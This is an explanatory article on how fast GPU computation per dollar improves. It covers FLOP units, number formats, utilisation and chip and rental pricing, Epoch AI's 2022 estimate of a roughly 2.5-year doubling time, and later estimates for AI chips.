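# The GPU price-performance trend: how fast computation per dollar improves

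## What a FLOP-per-dollar figure measures

GPU price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar buys in a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that carries out many calculations at the same time. Most large AI models train on GPUs or similar chips, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), so price-performance largely determines how much computation an AI developer can afford. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, used data on 470 GPU models from 2006 to 2021 to estimate that price-performance doubles about every 2.5 years. They estimated a shorter doubling time of 2.07 years for the GPUs that machine-learning researchers commonly use (ML GPUs), and a longer one of 2.95 years for the GPUs with the best price-performance in each month.

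### Operations, speeds and number formats

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores as digits plus an exponent. The legal definition in Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act also includes assignments, in which the computer only stores a value. FLOP is a unit of amount, like the litre, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a unit of speed, like litres per minute. The two are often confused because "FLOPs" for an amount and "FLOPS" for a speed differ only in a capital letter, which is why a post on the forum LessWrong is titled *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs, use FLOP or FLOP/s instead*. Modern chips run at hundreds of trillions of FLOP/s, or hundreds of TFLOP/s.

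A chip's speed depends on the number format, meaning how many bits it uses for each number. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 and its variant BF16 use 16, and some formats use 8. Smaller numbers need less circuitry and less memory, and halving the bits usually doubles peak speed, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*, a database of how many AI chips each maker sells. Neural network training tolerates the lost precision quite well. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) measures the training speed of an eight-billion-parameter language model with 4-bit arithmetic.

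The other big influence is the tensor core, a unit inside the chip that only multiplies matrices and adds up the results, which is most of the arithmetic in AI training. NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI chips, first put tensor cores into its V100 GPU (NVIDIA, 2022). *peak FLOPS*, by the computing engineer Glenn Lockwood, explains the headline speed of the later H100. Its 528 tensor cores each perform 512 multiply-and-add steps per clock tick in BF16, each step counts as two FLOP, and the clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second, which gives 989 TFLOP/s. The H100's ordinary arithmetic units reach 67 TFLOP/s in FP32, about a fifteenth as much. That gap is unusually wide. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that AI chips were on average about 8 times faster using tensor cores in FP16 than they were in FP32.

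NVIDIA's product page lists the H100 at 1,979 TFLOP/s for FP16. That figure assumes "structured sparsity", which lets the chip skip zeros when two of every four values in a matrix are zero. It includes the skipped operations, which the chip never performs. The right figure for ordinary ("dense") training is half that, or 989 TFLOP/s. The same correction applies to newer chips. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* takes NVIDIA's 360,000 TFLOP/s for a rack of 72 GB200 chips and divides it by 72 and then by two to get 2,500 TFLOP/s per chip.

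### Peak and achieved speed

All of these are peak figures, and real workloads fall well short of them because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The share of peak that a workload achieves is its utilisation. Epoch AI's 2023 hardware study gives a range of 20% to 70% for AI training, and Epoch AI's notes on estimating training compute narrow that to 30–50% for large runs across many chips. Recent runs can be lower. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records 21% on NVIDIA's B300 chips once training had settled, and 18% after counting the slow periods that followed restarts. Utilisation is lower still in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own trial outputs. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes 5–20% for it, against 15–35% for the main training phase.

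The peak speed on a specification sheet is not always a reliable upper limit. *LLMQ* (2025), a study of training on cheaper GPUs, timed one large matrix multiplication, a task that suits GPUs about as well as any. An L40S reached 270 of its advertised 362 TFLOP/s, or 75%, while a 5060 Ti, a consumer card, reached 108% of its advertised peak.

Estimating compute from a hardware log requires a utilisation figure. OpenAI disclosed that its image model ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 V100-days, equivalent to 2,500 V100 chips working for one day. Epoch AI multiplies this by the V100's 125 TFLOP/s, 86,400 seconds a day and an assumed utilisation of 0.3 to get 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

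### From speed per dollar to computation per dollar

Price-performance, in FLOP/s per dollar, is a speed divided by a price. It is the quantity in the 2022 estimate. Forecasters mostly want something else, the total computation a dollar buys over the life of the chip. That is FLOP per dollar, the unit in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model of AI timelines. The conversion is:

FLOP per dollar = (peak FLOP/s ÷ price) × seconds of working life × utilisation

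The H100 is a useful example because it and its close variant, the H200, together drew more spending than any other AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI puts the H100's typical price in 2023 at $30,000. Dividing 990 TFLOP/s by $30,000 gives 3.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. Two years contain 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, so over that time a dollar buys about 2.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP if the chip always runs at full speed, and about 7 × 10¹⁷ at one-third utilisation. The table repeats the calculation for plain FP32.

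| H100 at $30,000 | Peak speed | FLOP/s per dollar | FLOP per dollar, two years at peak | FLOP per dollar, two years at one-third utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor FP16 | 990 TFLOP/s | 3.3 × 10¹⁰ | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ | 6.9 × 10¹⁷ |
| Plain FP32 | 67 TFLOP/s | 2.2 × 10⁹ | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 4.7 × 10¹⁶ |

The two rows describe the same chip at the same price but differ by a factor of 15. The 2022 estimate and Our World in Data's chart *GPU computational performance per dollar* both use FP32 speeds, but modern training typically uses faster, lower-precision arithmetic, according to the chart's notes. A reader who takes a level, rather than a growth rate, from an FP32 series and applies it to a model trained in FP16 could be off by a factor of ten.

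Epoch AI's 2023 study adopted the two-year working life from Cotra as a convention, and other choices are defensible. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) assume that a chip loses value as better chips appear, at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 28% in the first year. Under their formula, a year's use of a new chip costs about 32% of its price. This is equivalent to a working life of 3.1 years and would raise the 7 × 10¹⁷ above to about 1.1 × 10¹⁸. The method is somewhat circular, because they took the 0.14 from Epoch AI's own price-performance trend for ML GPUs. Lifespan also affects the annual cost of whole facilities. In Epoch AI's cost model of a one-gigawatt data centre, that cost is about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

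### What counts as the price

Most AI chips, unlike consumer graphics cards, have no single list price, so Epoch AI bases its price data on reported transactions, executives' statements and the value of large orders. Its H100 price falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025, which alone raises the chip's price-performance by 15%. Until recently, Google and Amazon didn't sell their chips to outsiders, so for those chips Epoch AI uses what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. That leaves out the profit margin an outside buyer would pay, and makes these chips look cheaper relative to NVIDIA's than their engineering alone would justify. Comparisons across years also need prices adjusted for inflation.

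The chips used to train large models sit in servers with processors, memory and cabling, and the servers need a network. Cottier and colleagues found that NVIDIA's eight-GPU servers cost about 1.64 times as much as eight GPUs alone. Networking between servers multiplies the cost by roughly another 1.23. Together these double the cost per chip, so a $30,000 H100 costs about $60,000 as part of a cluster, and 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar falls to about 3.4 × 10¹⁷. Across the frontier models in their data, chips made up 44% of the cost of hardware and energy, the rest of the server 29%, networking 17% and energy about 9%. These figures exclude the building, its staff and its maintenance.

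Some price series already include the server. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* reports $40,555 per GPU for new servers of the H100's generation, which isn't directly comparable to a $26,000 price for a bare H100. The index uses sellers' asking prices, and the most expensive H100 listing was 1.7 times the price of the cheapest.

Hourly rental is a different route to the same quantity, and it needs no assumption about working life:

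FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP/s × 3,600 × utilisation ÷ price per hour

Rental prices cover electricity, buildings and the provider's profit as well as the hardware. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of actual deals stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. At one-third utilisation, these prices give 4.3 × 10¹⁷ and 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. For comparison, $30,000 spread over two years is $1.71 an hour. Cottier and colleagues found that training cost estimates based on rental prices were, on average, about twice those based on hardware and energy. They consider the rental-based estimates too high for developers who own their chips or have private deals.

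Defensible FLOP-per-dollar figures for the H100 can differ by a factor of two depending on whether the price is for a bare chip or a fully serviced one, even with the same assumptions about utilisation and working life.

### Doubling times and growth rates

If a quantity doubles every T years, it grows by a factor of 2^(1/T) each year and 2^(10/T) each decade. A tenfold gain takes 3.32 × T years. Some authors prefer orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year, which is 0.301 ÷ T. For the three doubling times in the 2022 report:

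| GPUs | Doubling time | Annual growth | OOMs per year | Years to a tenfold gain | Gain per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML GPUs | 2.07 years | 40% | 0.15 | 6.9 | 28 times |
| All GPUs | 2.46 years | 33% | 0.12 | 8.2 | 17 times |
| Top GPUs | 2.95 years | 26% | 0.10 | 9.8 | 10 times |

These rates describe FLOP/s per dollar. They also apply to FLOP per dollar only if working life and utilisation stay the same from one generation of chips to the next, so that they affect the level but not the growth rate. If utilisation fell from 33% to 21% over a decade, the middle row's gain of 17 times would shrink to about 10.5. A change of number format can have a much larger effect in the opposite direction. At a doubling time of 2.46 years, the factor of 15 between the H100's FP32 and tensor FP16 speeds equals nearly ten years of growth, but a developer who switches formats gets that gain only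 once.

### Spending and training compute

Forecasters care about FLOP per dollar because of a simple identity:

training compute = spending × FLOP per dollar

At 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, $100 million buys a training run of 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The spending and the FLOP-per-dollar figure have to cover the same costs. If the $100 million must also pay for servers and networking, the run shrinks to about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Spending here also means the part of the hardware's life that the run uses up, rather than the hardware's full purchase price. For OpenAI's GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost $800 million to acquire, while the final training run used only $40 million of hardware value and energy. Counting the full $800 million as spending would overstate the compute twentyfold.

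Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training frontier models rose 2.4 times a year from 2016. Multiplied by a 33% annual improvement in FLOP per dollar, that implies training compute growing about 3.2 times a year, mostly because of bigger budgets. With a fixed budget, compute grows only as fast as FLOP per dollar improves. After ten years, the same money would buy 2.7 times as much compute at the 2.07-year doubling time as at the 2.95-year one.

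## How the 2022 report estimated the trend

### Building the dataset

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu combined two existing datasets. The Median Group, a research group, had collected speeds and prices for 223 NVIDIA and AMD GPUs. The second dataset came from *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019), by Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues at Northeastern University. It contained the specifications of 4,031 processors released since 2000, of which 1,929 were GPUs and the rest were central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run ordinary software. The paper covers speed and energy use rather than cost, but the dataset included prices for 413 of the GPUs.

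The two sets have 636 entries in total, and Epoch AI's final dataset has 470. Most of the missing entries were presumably duplicates. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu removed duplicates of GPUs that appeared in both sets, and merged versions of a product that had essentially the same specifications. They also dropped about 15 models from before 2006. Those chips predate general-purpose computing on GPUs (CUDA, NVIDIA's software for it, came out in 2007), and almost none of their data sheets list a FLOP/s figure, so Hobbhahn and Besiroglu couldn't check the Median Group's numbers for them. They also discarded the FP16 speeds of 20 GPUs, which were about 60 times lower than the same chips' FP32 speeds and looked like errors, but this doesn't affect the main FP32 result.

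In the source data, Sun and colleagues count only one chip on boards that carry two, and they use a chip's base clock speed rather than the higher "boost" speed it can reach for short periods. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu don't say whether the Median Group followed the same conventions. They also don't mention adjusting prices for inflation.

### The fit and its results

The method is a linear regression on a logarithmic scale:

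log₁₀(FLOP/s per dollar) = a + b × release date

Constant percentage growth appears as a straight line on this scale, and a GPU twice as good as the trend counts equally in 2006 and in 2021. The slope b is the growth rate in OOMs per year. For all 470 GPUs it is 0.122, which gives the doubling time of 2.46 years. Epoch AI also ran the same regression on three smaller groups of GPUs, and on speed alone. The numbers in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

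| GPUs | Number | Doubling time, FLOP/s per dollar | Doubling time, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All GPUs, FP32 | 470 | 2.46 years (2.24–2.72) | 2.31 years (2.14–2.51) |
| ML GPUs, FP32 | 26 | 2.07 years (1.54–3.13) | 2.00 years (1.69–2.43) |
| Best price-performance each month, FP32 | 57 | 2.95 years (2.54–3.52) | 2.69 years (2.40–3.30) |
| GPUs with FP16 data, FP16 | 91 | 2.30 years (1.69–3.62) | 2.91 years (1.94–5.83) |

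In the first row of the table, speed grew slightly faster than speed per dollar, which means that the average price of a GPU in the dataset rose by just under 2% a year. That is close to US inflation over the period, as would be expected if the prices were unadjusted and GPUs had stayed equally expensive in real terms. Adjusting for 2% inflation would shorten the doubling time from 2.46 to about 2.3 years. Epoch AI's 2023 hardware study, which does describe an inflation adjustment, again gives 2.5 years for general GPUs. The correction is smaller than the differences between the groups in the table.

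Hobbhahn and Besiroglu call the rate for the best GPUs significantly slower than the overall rate. The two intervals overlap, but that doesn't rule out a significant difference. A rough test based on the published intervals puts the difference almost exactly at the usual 5% threshold. That test treats the groups as independent samples, which they aren't, because the 57 best GPUs are also among the 470.

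Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found no statistically significant difference between FP16 and FP32, so they used the format with more data, a choice that Hobbhahn later had doubts about. But the interval for FP16, 1.69 to 3.62 years, is so wide that FP16 price-performance could have been improving much faster than FP32 without the difference being statistically significant.

### Why 2.5 years and not 2.07

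For the ML figure, which AI forecasters might expect to be the relevant one, Epoch AI started with 42 GPU models that researchers had used in 75 papers on milestone AI systems, and found 26 of them in the dataset. These are too few to establish that ML GPUs improved faster than the rest, since the confidence interval easily includes the 2.46-year doubling time for all GPUs.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also suspect a selection effect. The older ML GPUs had average price-performance for their time, while the newer ones were among the best available. If laboratories moved from average chips to very good ones, a trend fitted to the chips they used would rise faster than the technology improved. Over ten years, a shift to chips with 1.7 times better price-performance relative to others of their time would explain the whole gap between the doubling times of 2.46 and 2.07 years. Laboratories can't repeat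 that gain once they buy the best chips, so forecasts shouldn't include it.

The 2022 report concluded that a doubling time below two years or above three is implausible, and settled on about 2.5 years, the value Cotra had assumed in 2020. The selection argument is plausible, but the report offers it as a possible explanation and didn't test it.

### Earlier estimates

Earlier estimates of the doubling time range from 1.5 to about 5 years, mostly because their authors measured different things.

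| Estimate | What it measures | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus (2001) | Operations per second per dollar, computers since 1940 | 1.6 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) | Instructions per second per dollar, CPUs | 1.7 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) | FLOP/s per dollar, CPUs | 2.3 years |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014) | Instructions per second per dollar, mostly CPUs | 1.6 years |
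| Median Group (2018) | FP32 FLOP/s per dollar, GPUs | 1.5 years |
| Bergal (2020), launch prices | FP32 FLOP/s per dollar, cheapest GPUs | 3.8 years |
| Bergal (2020), selling prices | FP32 FLOP/s per dollar, cheapest GPUs | 5.1 years |
| Moore's law | Transistors on a chip | 2 years |
| Huang's law | GPU speed | 1.1 years |

The long-run studies are about a different technology. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares several of them and explains that the economist William Nordhaus and, later, Muehlhauser and Rieber drew much of their data from the same compilation by Hans Moravec, so their agreement on 1.6 years is not independent confirmation. Nordhaus's average also depends heavily on the period it covers, since growth was below 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and around 80% a year after 1980.

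The slowest estimates for GPUs come from Asya Bergal's *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (AI Impacts, 2020). Bergal adjusted prices for inflation and tracked the cheapest computation available at each date, rather than the average GPU. Using launch prices from late 2007, FP32 computation became ten times cheaper every 12.5 years. Using the prices shops and resellers actually charged from 2011 to 2020, it took 17 years. Bergal preferred the second figure because it captures the falling prices of older cards. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu attribute a doubling time of 4.4 years to this study. Bergal doesn't report that figure, but it is midway between the doubling times implied by the two results. Of Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's own series, the one for the best GPUs is closest to Bergal's method and also shows the slowest improvement.

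Bergal found that the price of the multiply-and-add operations that tensor cores perform fell much faster, about tenfold every five years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu didn't trust this result because, by their count, it was based on nine data points. Bergal thought the faster fall might partly be a one-off effect of chip designers giving more space to 16-bit arithmetic.

The Median Group's estimate of 1.5 years is the outlier in the other direction. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found problems in the group's estimates, which the group then corrected. The fitting method may also help explain the difference. The post *How rapidly are GPUs improving in price performance* appears to present the group's analysis. In the comments, one of the analysts explained that they had fitted a line on a logarithmic scale but given more weight to GPUs with higher values, because the data didn't look straight. Hobbhahn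 and Besiroglu don't describe any such weighting.

### Moore's law and Huang's law

Neither of these laws measures price. Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, so Hobbhahn and Besiroglu had to assume that speed grows at the same rate as transistor count to compare the law with their data. This assumption is only roughly true. Sun and colleagues found that the most important cause of faster GPUs was a rise in clock frequency, from around 600 MHz to 1.8 GHz, which is separate from transistor count.

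Huang's law is named after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and has no fixed definition. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu used a 25-fold improvement every five years, or a doubling every 1.08 years. The Chip Letter's *There’s a new law going on* quotes a much slower version from the Wall Street Journal in 2020, in which AI chips "more than double" in performance every two years. NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang’s Law* reports a thousandfold gain in a decade, of which a factor of 16 came from simpler number formats. The remaining factor of about 60 is equivalent to doubling every 1.7 years.

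A 2024 version is more extreme, at a thousandfold in eight years. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that it rests on just five GPUs or chip designs. The comparison starts with the P100's 19 TFLOP/s in FP16 and ends with the B200's 20,000 TFLOP/s in a 4-bit format with structured sparsity. In dense FP16, the B200 reaches about 2,500 TFLOP/s, so the like-for-like gain is about 130-fold. That is still a doubling every 1.1 years, helped by tensor cores, which the P100 lacked. Buyers paid for some of this speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the launch prices of each year's fastest NVIDIA datacentre GPUs rose by about 23% a year from 2007 to 2025.

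### Objections to the regression

Readers of the 2022 report raised several objections. One was that GPUs released at the same time differ in price-performance by more than a factor of ten, which seems to make a doubling time of "2.46 years" absurdly precise. But a slope can be precise when single points are not, because the errors average out:

standard error of b = scatter around the line ÷ (√n × spread of release dates)

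If the scatter around the trend has a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude (about a factor of three either way), and the 470 release dates are spread evenly over 15 years (a standard deviation of 4.3 years), then the standard error of the slope is 0.0053 orders of magnitude per year. This gives a 95% interval for the doubling time of about 2.3 to 2.7 years, which nearly matches the published interval.

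The formula assumes that each GPU is an independent observation, but GPUs of the same generation share a design, a manufacturing process and a pricing strategy. If the 470 models carry only as much information as 100 independent ones, the interval widens to roughly 2.1 to 3.0 years. "About 2.5 years" is a fair summary, because the estimate is too uncertain for a third digit to be meaningful.

Another reader thought the data before 2008 looked different from the rest, and guessed by eye that the doubling time since then was more than four years. The worry is reasonable, because points at either end of a time series have the most influence on its slope. One possible cause is the change from graphics chips to general-purpose ones, which a commenter on the Median Group's data linked to its rapid gains from 2007 to 2012. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu didn't publish a fit with a later start date, but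 other data suggest the effect is modest. When Bergal moved the start of the launch-price series from 2007 to 2011, the time for a tenfold improvement rose only from 12.5 to 13.5 years. Epoch AI's later set of ML chips begins in 2010 and still gives a doubling time of 2.1 years, although the selection effect could be shortening that estimate.

Huang's law implies much faster growth than the dataset shows, wherever its trend line starts on the chart. Over 15 years, a 25-fold gain every five years multiplies speed by about 15,600, while the speeds in the dataset grew about 90-fold. One complaint about the chart was that all the trend lines start from the same point on the left, so a steep one soon rises far above the data. A lower starting point would make the Huang's law line fit better, but even the best-placed line with that slope would be wrong by a factor of 13 at each end.

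Peak FLOP/s ignores the time chips spend waiting for data from memory, and this objection is harder to answer. AI Impacts argued in 2017 that real performance is lower than peak by a roughly constant factor, which would leave the growth rate unchanged. In support, it found that price-performance on Passmark, a benchmark of real GPU performance, improved tenfold every 12 years, within the range of 10 to 16 years it found using peak speeds. But Passmark doesn't measure AI training, and Epoch AI found that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory, has grown more slowly than speed. For general GPUs, bandwidth doubled every 3.64 years, while speed doubled every 2.3 years. At those rates, bandwidth per operation falls about fivefold over 15 years. The 2022 estimate is therefore probably too optimistic for work that depends on moving data.

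Missing prices could also bias the result. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found speeds for 1,848 GPUs, but only about a quarter of those also had a known price. The GPUs with prices tended to be faster, perhaps because people use powerful GPUs more and so record their prices more often. Speed grew at nearly the same rate in both sets, which is good evidence that the sample doesn't distort the growth in speed, but not evidence of how the missing prices changed. Prices are probably missing most often for the chips that matter most to AI. Del Sozzo and colleagues left about a third of NVIDIA's datacentre GPUs out of their price analysis because they couldn't find precise launch prices.

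Hobbhahn and Besiroglu published their code but said they couldn't publish the dataset, so outsiders can't rerun the regression from 2008, adjust the prices for inflation or check which models were removed as duplicates.

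## Which rate fits today's AI chips

For the chips that now train large AI models, a doubling time of about two years fits better than 2.5 years, as long as the price covers only the chip and the speed is for 16-bit arithmetic. For complete servers and clusters, 2.5 years is still about right. A doubling time of 1.7 years describes what buyers got for their money between 2023 and 2025, but it depends heavily on a single change of chip generation.

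Epoch AI publishes both the fast rate and the slow one. *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, gives growth of 49% a year since 2023, or a doubling every 1.7 years. *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated two weeks later, gives a doubling about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, and treats that pattern as continuing with NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. The estimates differ because analysts have to choose a number format, a set of chips, a price, and a weight for each chip.

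| Estimate | Chips and period | Speed | Price | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 machine-learning chips, 2010–2023 | FP32, no tensor cores | Release price or cloud rental, constant dollars | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Leading datacentre GPUs, up to 2024 | FP16 and FP32 | One-eighth of an eight-GPU server, constant dollars | 2.6 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | NVIDIA datacentre GPUs, 2007–2025 | FP16, with tensor cores once available | Release price, not adjusted for inflation | 2.0 years |
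| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | NVIDIA datacentre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 32-bit, with tensor cores once available | Release price, not adjusted for inflation | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 AI chips weighted by sales, 2023–2025 | Operations per second × bits | Purchase price or production cost, constant dollars | 1.7 years |

### Number format

After the 2022 report, Hobbhahn changed his mind about what the FP32 data implied. He had concluded from it that computing power was growing more slowly than people thought, and that AI progress came mostly from bigger budgets. He still thinks spending contributed the most, but he now believes the computation available for AI has probably grown faster than Moore's law, because FP32 speeds leave out the gains from tensor cores and shorter number formats. He wrote that he and Besiroglu had known this at the time and should have emphasised it more.

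FP32 price-performance is also a poor way to rank chips for AI. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, the chip that scored best on it was AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a gaming card, at about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar over two years. The H100 gets 1.4 × 10¹⁷ on the same measure, a thirtieth as much. AI developers still spent tens of billions of dollars on H100s because they wanted the tensor cores, and the memory and connections that let thousands of chips work together.

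The 2023 study estimates that price-performance for machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years (90% interval 1.6 to 2.9), but this figure is still for FP32. The study treats the eightfold gain from tensor FP16 separately, as a jump in performance rather than part of the trend. It does the same with the average gains of about 5 times from tensor cores in TF32 (a 19-bit format that NVIDIA designed as a substitute for FP32) and 13 times from 8-bit integers.

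There is little room for more such jumps. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible before a number has a single bit. Epoch AI judges that developers had captured most of the easy gains by 2025. Part of the jump also came from redesigning the chip, since tensor cores take up area that other circuits could have used. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 64-bit speed of NVIDIA's fastest chips peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since, as NVIDIA gave priority to AI arithmetic. This source of gains is limited, because 64-bit circuits can be removed only once. The gains also arrive slowly. According to Epoch AI, new formats took three to four years to come into wide use in past cycles.

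Any trend that runs across such a jump will look steeper than the underlying progress. Epoch AI illustrates falling costs by comparing NVIDIA's H100 of 2022 with its P100 of 2016. The H100 cost six times as much but does 17 times as much computation per dollar, equivalent to a doubling every 1.5 years. Those figures imply that the H100 is about 100 times as fast, but in FP16 it is only 52 times as fast (989 against 19 TFLOP/s), so the comparison evidently uses the H100's 8-bit speed. With FP16 for both chips, computation per dollar rose about 8.7-fold, or a doubling every 1.9 years.

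### Which chips, and at what price

Del Sozzo and colleagues studied 102 NVIDIA datacentre GPUs, the chips that most AI developers actually use. Their speed in FP16 grew 62.3% a year while release prices rose 14.8% a year. Dividing one by the other gives the growth in speed per dollar:

1.623 ÷ 1.148 ≈ 1.41

Their direct estimate is 40.8% a year, or a doubling every 2.0 years. It is slightly lower than this division implies, partly because the price data cover fewer chips. For 32-bit arithmetic, they found 31.3% a year, or a doubling every 2.5 years. This matches the 2022 estimate for all GPUs, but partly by coincidence, because their 32-bit series switches to TF32 on tensor cores from 2020.

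These growth rates are in nominal dollars. With inflation at about 2.5% a year, the FP16 rate would be about 44% in constant dollars, a doubling time of 1.9 years.

Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that Epoch AI's earlier studies gave too much weight to rarely used chips and were wrong to analyse tensor cores separately from ordinary arithmetic units. The two compete for space on the chip, so a designer can trade one for the other. This is a good reason to combine them when describing the past, but a weaker one when forecasting. The combined series starts with chips that had neither FP16 hardware nor tensor cores and ends with chips that have both, so some of its growth could come from a change that has already happened. If that change was worth a factor of eight, it contributed about 12% a year over 18 years. By this crude calculation, the FP16 rate without it would be roughly 25% a year,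 which doubles price-performance in about three years instead of two.

The choice between typical chips and the fastest ones matters less. Del Sozzo and colleagues also fitted trends to the fastest NVIDIA GPU of each year. For these chips, speed per dollar grew only two to three percentage points a year more slowly than for the whole set, because their higher prices cancelled out their faster gains in speed.

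Del Sozzo and colleagues report that Baily and colleagues found the cost of FP32 computation fell about 24% a year across a much wider set of GPUs, including those in laptops and desktops. That is equivalent to speed per dollar rising 32% a year, or doubling every 2.5 years. So the 2022 result holds up quite well for what it measured.

Release prices are the weakest part of all these estimates, because most AI chips have no list price. Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware*, a database of more than 180 AI chips, fills in release prices from news coverage and price archives. Del Sozzo and colleagues took some of their prices from Epoch AI, so the two sets of estimates aren't fully independent.

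Including the rest of the server lowers the rate. For its 2024 estimate, Epoch AI took the price of NVIDIA's eight-GPU DGX server when each GPU came out, divided it by eight, and adjusted for inflation with a producer price index. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the result as 30% a year, which means performance per dollar doubles every 2.6 years. The estimate also uses a different set of chips and a different measure of inflation, so server costs may not explain the whole gap.

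Price-performance has improved at a similar rate for complete AI supercomputers. Epoch AI found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months, while their acquisition cost doubled every 13 months. Performance therefore doubled 1.33 times a year and cost 0.92 times, so performance per dollar doubled 0.41 times a year, or once every 2.4 years. A forecaster budgeting for whole clusters has good reason to keep to a doubling time of about 2.5 years.

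### Weighting by sales

A regression on release dates treats a chip that sold in the millions the same as one that hardly sold at all. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate instead measures what the average dollar bought in each quarter:

performance per dollar = Σ (speed × bits × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

The sums cover the 24 chips in the data. US export rules also use speed times bits, which they call Total Processing Performance. A chip that doubles its speed by halving the number of bits gets the same score, so the measure excludes most gains from shorter number formats.

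Performance per dollar rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. An exponential fit gives growth of 49% a year, or a doubling time of 1.7 years (90% interval 1.4 to 2.3 years). In nominal dollars, the growth rate is 45% a year.

Almost all the growth came after mid-2024. Until then, most spending went to a single product line, the H100 and H200, and price-performance rose only 6% a year, mostly through small price cuts. In the fourth quarter of 2024, NVIDIA's GB200, a Blackwell chip, accounted for 20% of spending. By the end of 2025, the GB200 and its successor, the GB300, accounted for 79%. At the start of those five quarters, the average dollar bought about as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100 in 2025. By the end, it bought 2.3 times as much.

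Export rules had a small effect too. The H20, a chip that NVIDIA slowed down for sale in China, gives about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. It made up about a tenth of spending in early 2025 and had disappeared from the data by the end of the year, which raised average performance per dollar without any chip getting better.

Twelve quarters are too few to establish a long-run rate when they contain one big step. The average in the last quarter was 2.5 times that in the first, or growth of 40% a year. The fitted line is steeper than that because of where the step falls. If the series had ended in mid-2024, the estimated growth would have been close to zero, and a longer series would probably include another flat stretch before the next generation of chips took over. The published interval reflects the scatter within these quarters but not the timing of the next generation. Neighbouring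 quarters also contain mostly the same chips at the same prices, so the data carry less information than twelve independent observations would.

The result also depends on two decisions about how to score particular chips. One is which number format to use for the GB300. The closely related B300 reaches 4,500 TFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic and 14,000 in 4-bit, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Halving the bits normally doubles a chip's speed, but here it triples it, so the chip scores much higher in 4-bit even after the adjustment for bits (56,000 trillion bit-operations per second against 36,000). Epoch AI rates the GB300 at roughly 200 times the performance of the P100. The P100's 19 TFLOP/s in FP16 is about 300 trillion bit-operations per second, so the GB300's score must be around 60,000, which matches only its 4-bit speed. A developer who trains in 8 or 16 bits gets about two-thirds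 of that, and would find the GB300 about 12% worse value than the GB200.

The other decision is to price Google's and Amazon's chips close to production cost, without the large profit margin in NVIDIA's prices. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e scored 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar and Amazon's Trainium2 scored 4.4, while NVIDIA's GB300 scored 2.3. Some of this advantage reaches customers. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that Google's newer TPUv7 gave up to 50% better measured performance per dollar than NVIDIA's B200 and B300 when running one language model in 8-bit arithmetic. That is much smaller than the 2.5-fold gap between the TPU v6e and the GB300 in Epoch AI's data.

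Epoch AI publishes the quarterly figures, so it is possible to refit the trend with different choices:

| Change to the 2026 estimate | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 1.7 years |
| Score the GB300 at two-thirds, as for 8- or 16-bit work | 40% | 2.0 years |
| Leave out the TPU v6e and Trainium2 | 40% | 2.1 years |
| Both changes | 30% | 2.6 years |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, since Google and Amazon get cheaper computation from their own chips. But a forecaster who wants the rate for an ordinary buyer training in 16 bits can't rely on 1.7 years.

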